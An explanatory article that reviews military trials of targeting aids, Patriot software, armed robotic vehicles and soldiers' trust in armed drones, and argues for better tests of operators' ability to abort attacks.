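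Neither factor significantly changed the number of enemy targets that soldiers missed. The aid also caused no practical increase in reaction time, which surprised the researcher. These results suggest that a reliable aid can protect friends without slowing soldiers or letting enemies escape. The reaction-time finding is more useful because people often object that such aids cause delay. The finding on missed enemies is less certain because 12 soldiers are too few to rule out a modest increase. The targets also could not shoot back, so soldiers did not have to weigh the benefit of a second look against the risk of being killed.

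### A Patriot test that could not separate crew from software

The Army wrote a new version of Patriot's software to correct many of the faults from 2003. A unit trained for its test from autumn 2005 to summer 2006. Friendly-fire engagements and the conditions that lead to them were still "all-too-frequent" during the test, according to Hawley, whose team evaluated the human side. The system dropped tracks or matched them wrongly, and crews lost their network connections, much as in the 2003 war.

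Because the crews were undertrained, the errors could have come from the software, the crews or both, so the Army's test does not show that the redesign failed. Separating the causes would require testing four groups, with well-trained and poorly trained crews each using the old and the new software. The Army tested only poorly trained crews with the new software. It also used undertrained crews to test the new fire coordination centre, which was supposed to give officers a better picture of the airspace without using up the few seconds they have to respond to a missile. The Army therefore could not tell whether a slow decision was due to the centre or to poor training.

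The Army's evaluators concluded that the new software demanded more of operators than the existing training standard prepared them for. If the Army had sent it to units without changing their training, those crews would have resembled the ones in the test. The errors may therefore be a better guide to how crews would have performed in service than to what the software could do.

In a 1990 review of operational tests, Hawley and a colleague had already found that poor crew preparation was one of the most common reasons testers failed to get answers to their questions. A simple safeguard is to test the crew before the weapon, and to postpone the trial if the crew falls short.

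### Armed robots that soldiers preferred to run by hand

In 2020, soldiers at Fort Carson, Colorado, operated armed robotic vehicles from inside a crewed one. *Evaluation of Human-Autonomy Team Trust for Weaponized Robotic Combat Vehicles* (Brewer, Baker and colleagues, 2022) reports the live-fire scores of four crews. A crew needed 70 points out of 100 to qualify in an engagement. Together, three crews qualified in 20 of their 21 engagements. The newest crew failed to qualify in four of its seven because it was slow to identify and destroy targets.

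The good scores are weak evidence about the automation, since the soldiers chose to do many tasks by hand, even after substantial training. They did so because the vehicles' speed was limited in autonomous mode, displays had technical faults, and the systems did not always make clear what had gone wrong. On a scale from 1 to 7, the robots' operators rated the vehicles' trustworthiness at 1.6 and the gunners rated it at 3.5. Gunners also rated the self-driving function poorly without having used it, and Brewer and colleagues suspect that they adopted the operators' opinion.

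Most research on aids is about people who rely on them too much. These crews made little use of them, which may have been sensible with unfinished equipment. But when crews rarely use a feature, a trial can appear successful without testing the feature it was meant to test. Testers should record how often crews use each function and separately score the engagements in which they used it. A gunnery score that rewards speed and hits is also a poor measure of judgment unless the course includes targets that the crew should not shoot.

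### An Army study of trust

The Army has since tried to measure soldiers' trust in armed drones and robots directly. *Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems* (Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) reports data collected from 114 soldiers at six events. The events ranged from a tabletop war game with 13 participants to three weeks of day and night mock battles in which a platoon used an armed drone with simulated munitions.

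At the live-fire event, eighteen soldiers dropped training rounds from drones until all three drones had broken, which ended the exercise. An armed four-legged robot also malfunctioned, and only four of the six soldiers assigned to it could adjust its sights and finish a round of practice. The breakdowns let researchers ask soldiers about trust just after a weapon had failed, but they left little evidence about how soldiers would use a working one.

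The questionnaire also had problems. The researchers wrote new questions because existing scales came mostly from civilians, or from young service members with little operational experience. They then used factor analysis, which finds groups of questions that people answer in similar ways. If the questionnaire measured trust cleanly, these groups should have matched recognisable parts of trust. Three made some sense: whether the device follows the plan and works, whether it is dangerous, and how it compares with a soldier. The fourth consisted of positive questions about trust, but the answers ran in the opposite direction from what was expected. Mezzacappa and colleagues conclude that this version "may not be a clear measure of trust", and partly blame confusing questions that asked two things at once.

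Even a perfect questionnaire would measure only how much a soldier trusts a drone, not whether that trust is well calibrated. A soldier who trusts a drone at 80 out of 100 is in danger if the drone does not deserve it. The study's video recordings of soldiers during missions may prove more useful, because they can show whether the soldiers checked the drone's work. The researchers were still analysing the recordings when they published.

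### How close the trials came to combat

| Trial | What was realistic | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| **Navy display** | Expert teams, ambiguous tracks, little time | Danger, and a real ship |
| **Rifle aid** | Soldiers firing live rounds | Targets that shoot back |
| **Patriot software** | A military unit using the new version | Crews trained to the required standard |
| **Drone operators** | Qualified, tired operators | Danger, and a rested group for comparison |
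| **Robotic vehicles** | Real vehicles and live rounds | Regular use of the automation |
| **Army trust study, mock battles** | Human opponents, day and night, for three weeks | Live rounds |

For safety reasons, testers can use real ammunition or real opponents, but not both at once. The mock battles probably come closest to the confusion of combat and the firing ranges to its physical demands, but neither makes a soldier believe that hesitating could be fatal.

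Small trials also struggle to measure rare mistakes. If one display leads crews to attack a friendly track at a rate *p*₁ and another at a rate *p*₂, the number of friendly tracks needed with each display is roughly

*n* = 7.84 × (*p*₁ + *p*₂) / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)².

Testers would need about 4,700 friendly tracks with each display to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from one mistake in 100 tracks to one in 200, at the usual 5% significance level. At 20 friendly tracks per scenario, that is 235 scenarios per display. The Navy ran 16 with its prototype and 16 without. This is why trials tend to report intermediate results, such as how early a crew identified a threat. These measures are reasonable, but a display could improve them without preventing the error that prompted the research.

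Better methods would help, as would larger numbers. In *Decisions, Decisions ... and Even More Decisions*, Salmon, Stanton and colleagues (2010) describe observing a live field trial of a digital system for planning and running land operations. They remark that people often claim, without appropriate scientific testing, that such systems bring faster and better decisions.

None of these trials directly measured whether operators can call off a weapon in flight in time, or whether they notice that a tracker has drifted to another object. None compared ways of showing the current firing mode, or tried a confirmation step that appears only when the evidence conflicts. The closest any trial came to testing a confidence display was the Navy's list of evidence for and against, which the researchers did not test separately.

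The newest assessment, *Software-Defined Defence* (Sofia, Mendez and colleagues, 2026), is a white paper published in August by the Munich research institute fortiss. It describes meaningful human control as a legal and engineering requirement but "not yet a validated interface". It schedules tests for 2029 and 2030 in which operators would try ways of overriding, intervening in and aborting attacks under realistic mission conditions. The quoted statement is a judgment in a research plan, not a trial result, and fortiss offers itself as a partner for the work.

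Their reason for waiting is that the methods for checking and explaining the AI must come first. That makes sense for the final test of a complete weapon, but a test of the abort control alone could start much sooner. Trained drone operators could run a series of simulated attacks in which someone walks into view at different distances from the target. Repeating the test at the end of a 12-hour duty day would show how much later tired operators press the abort button.
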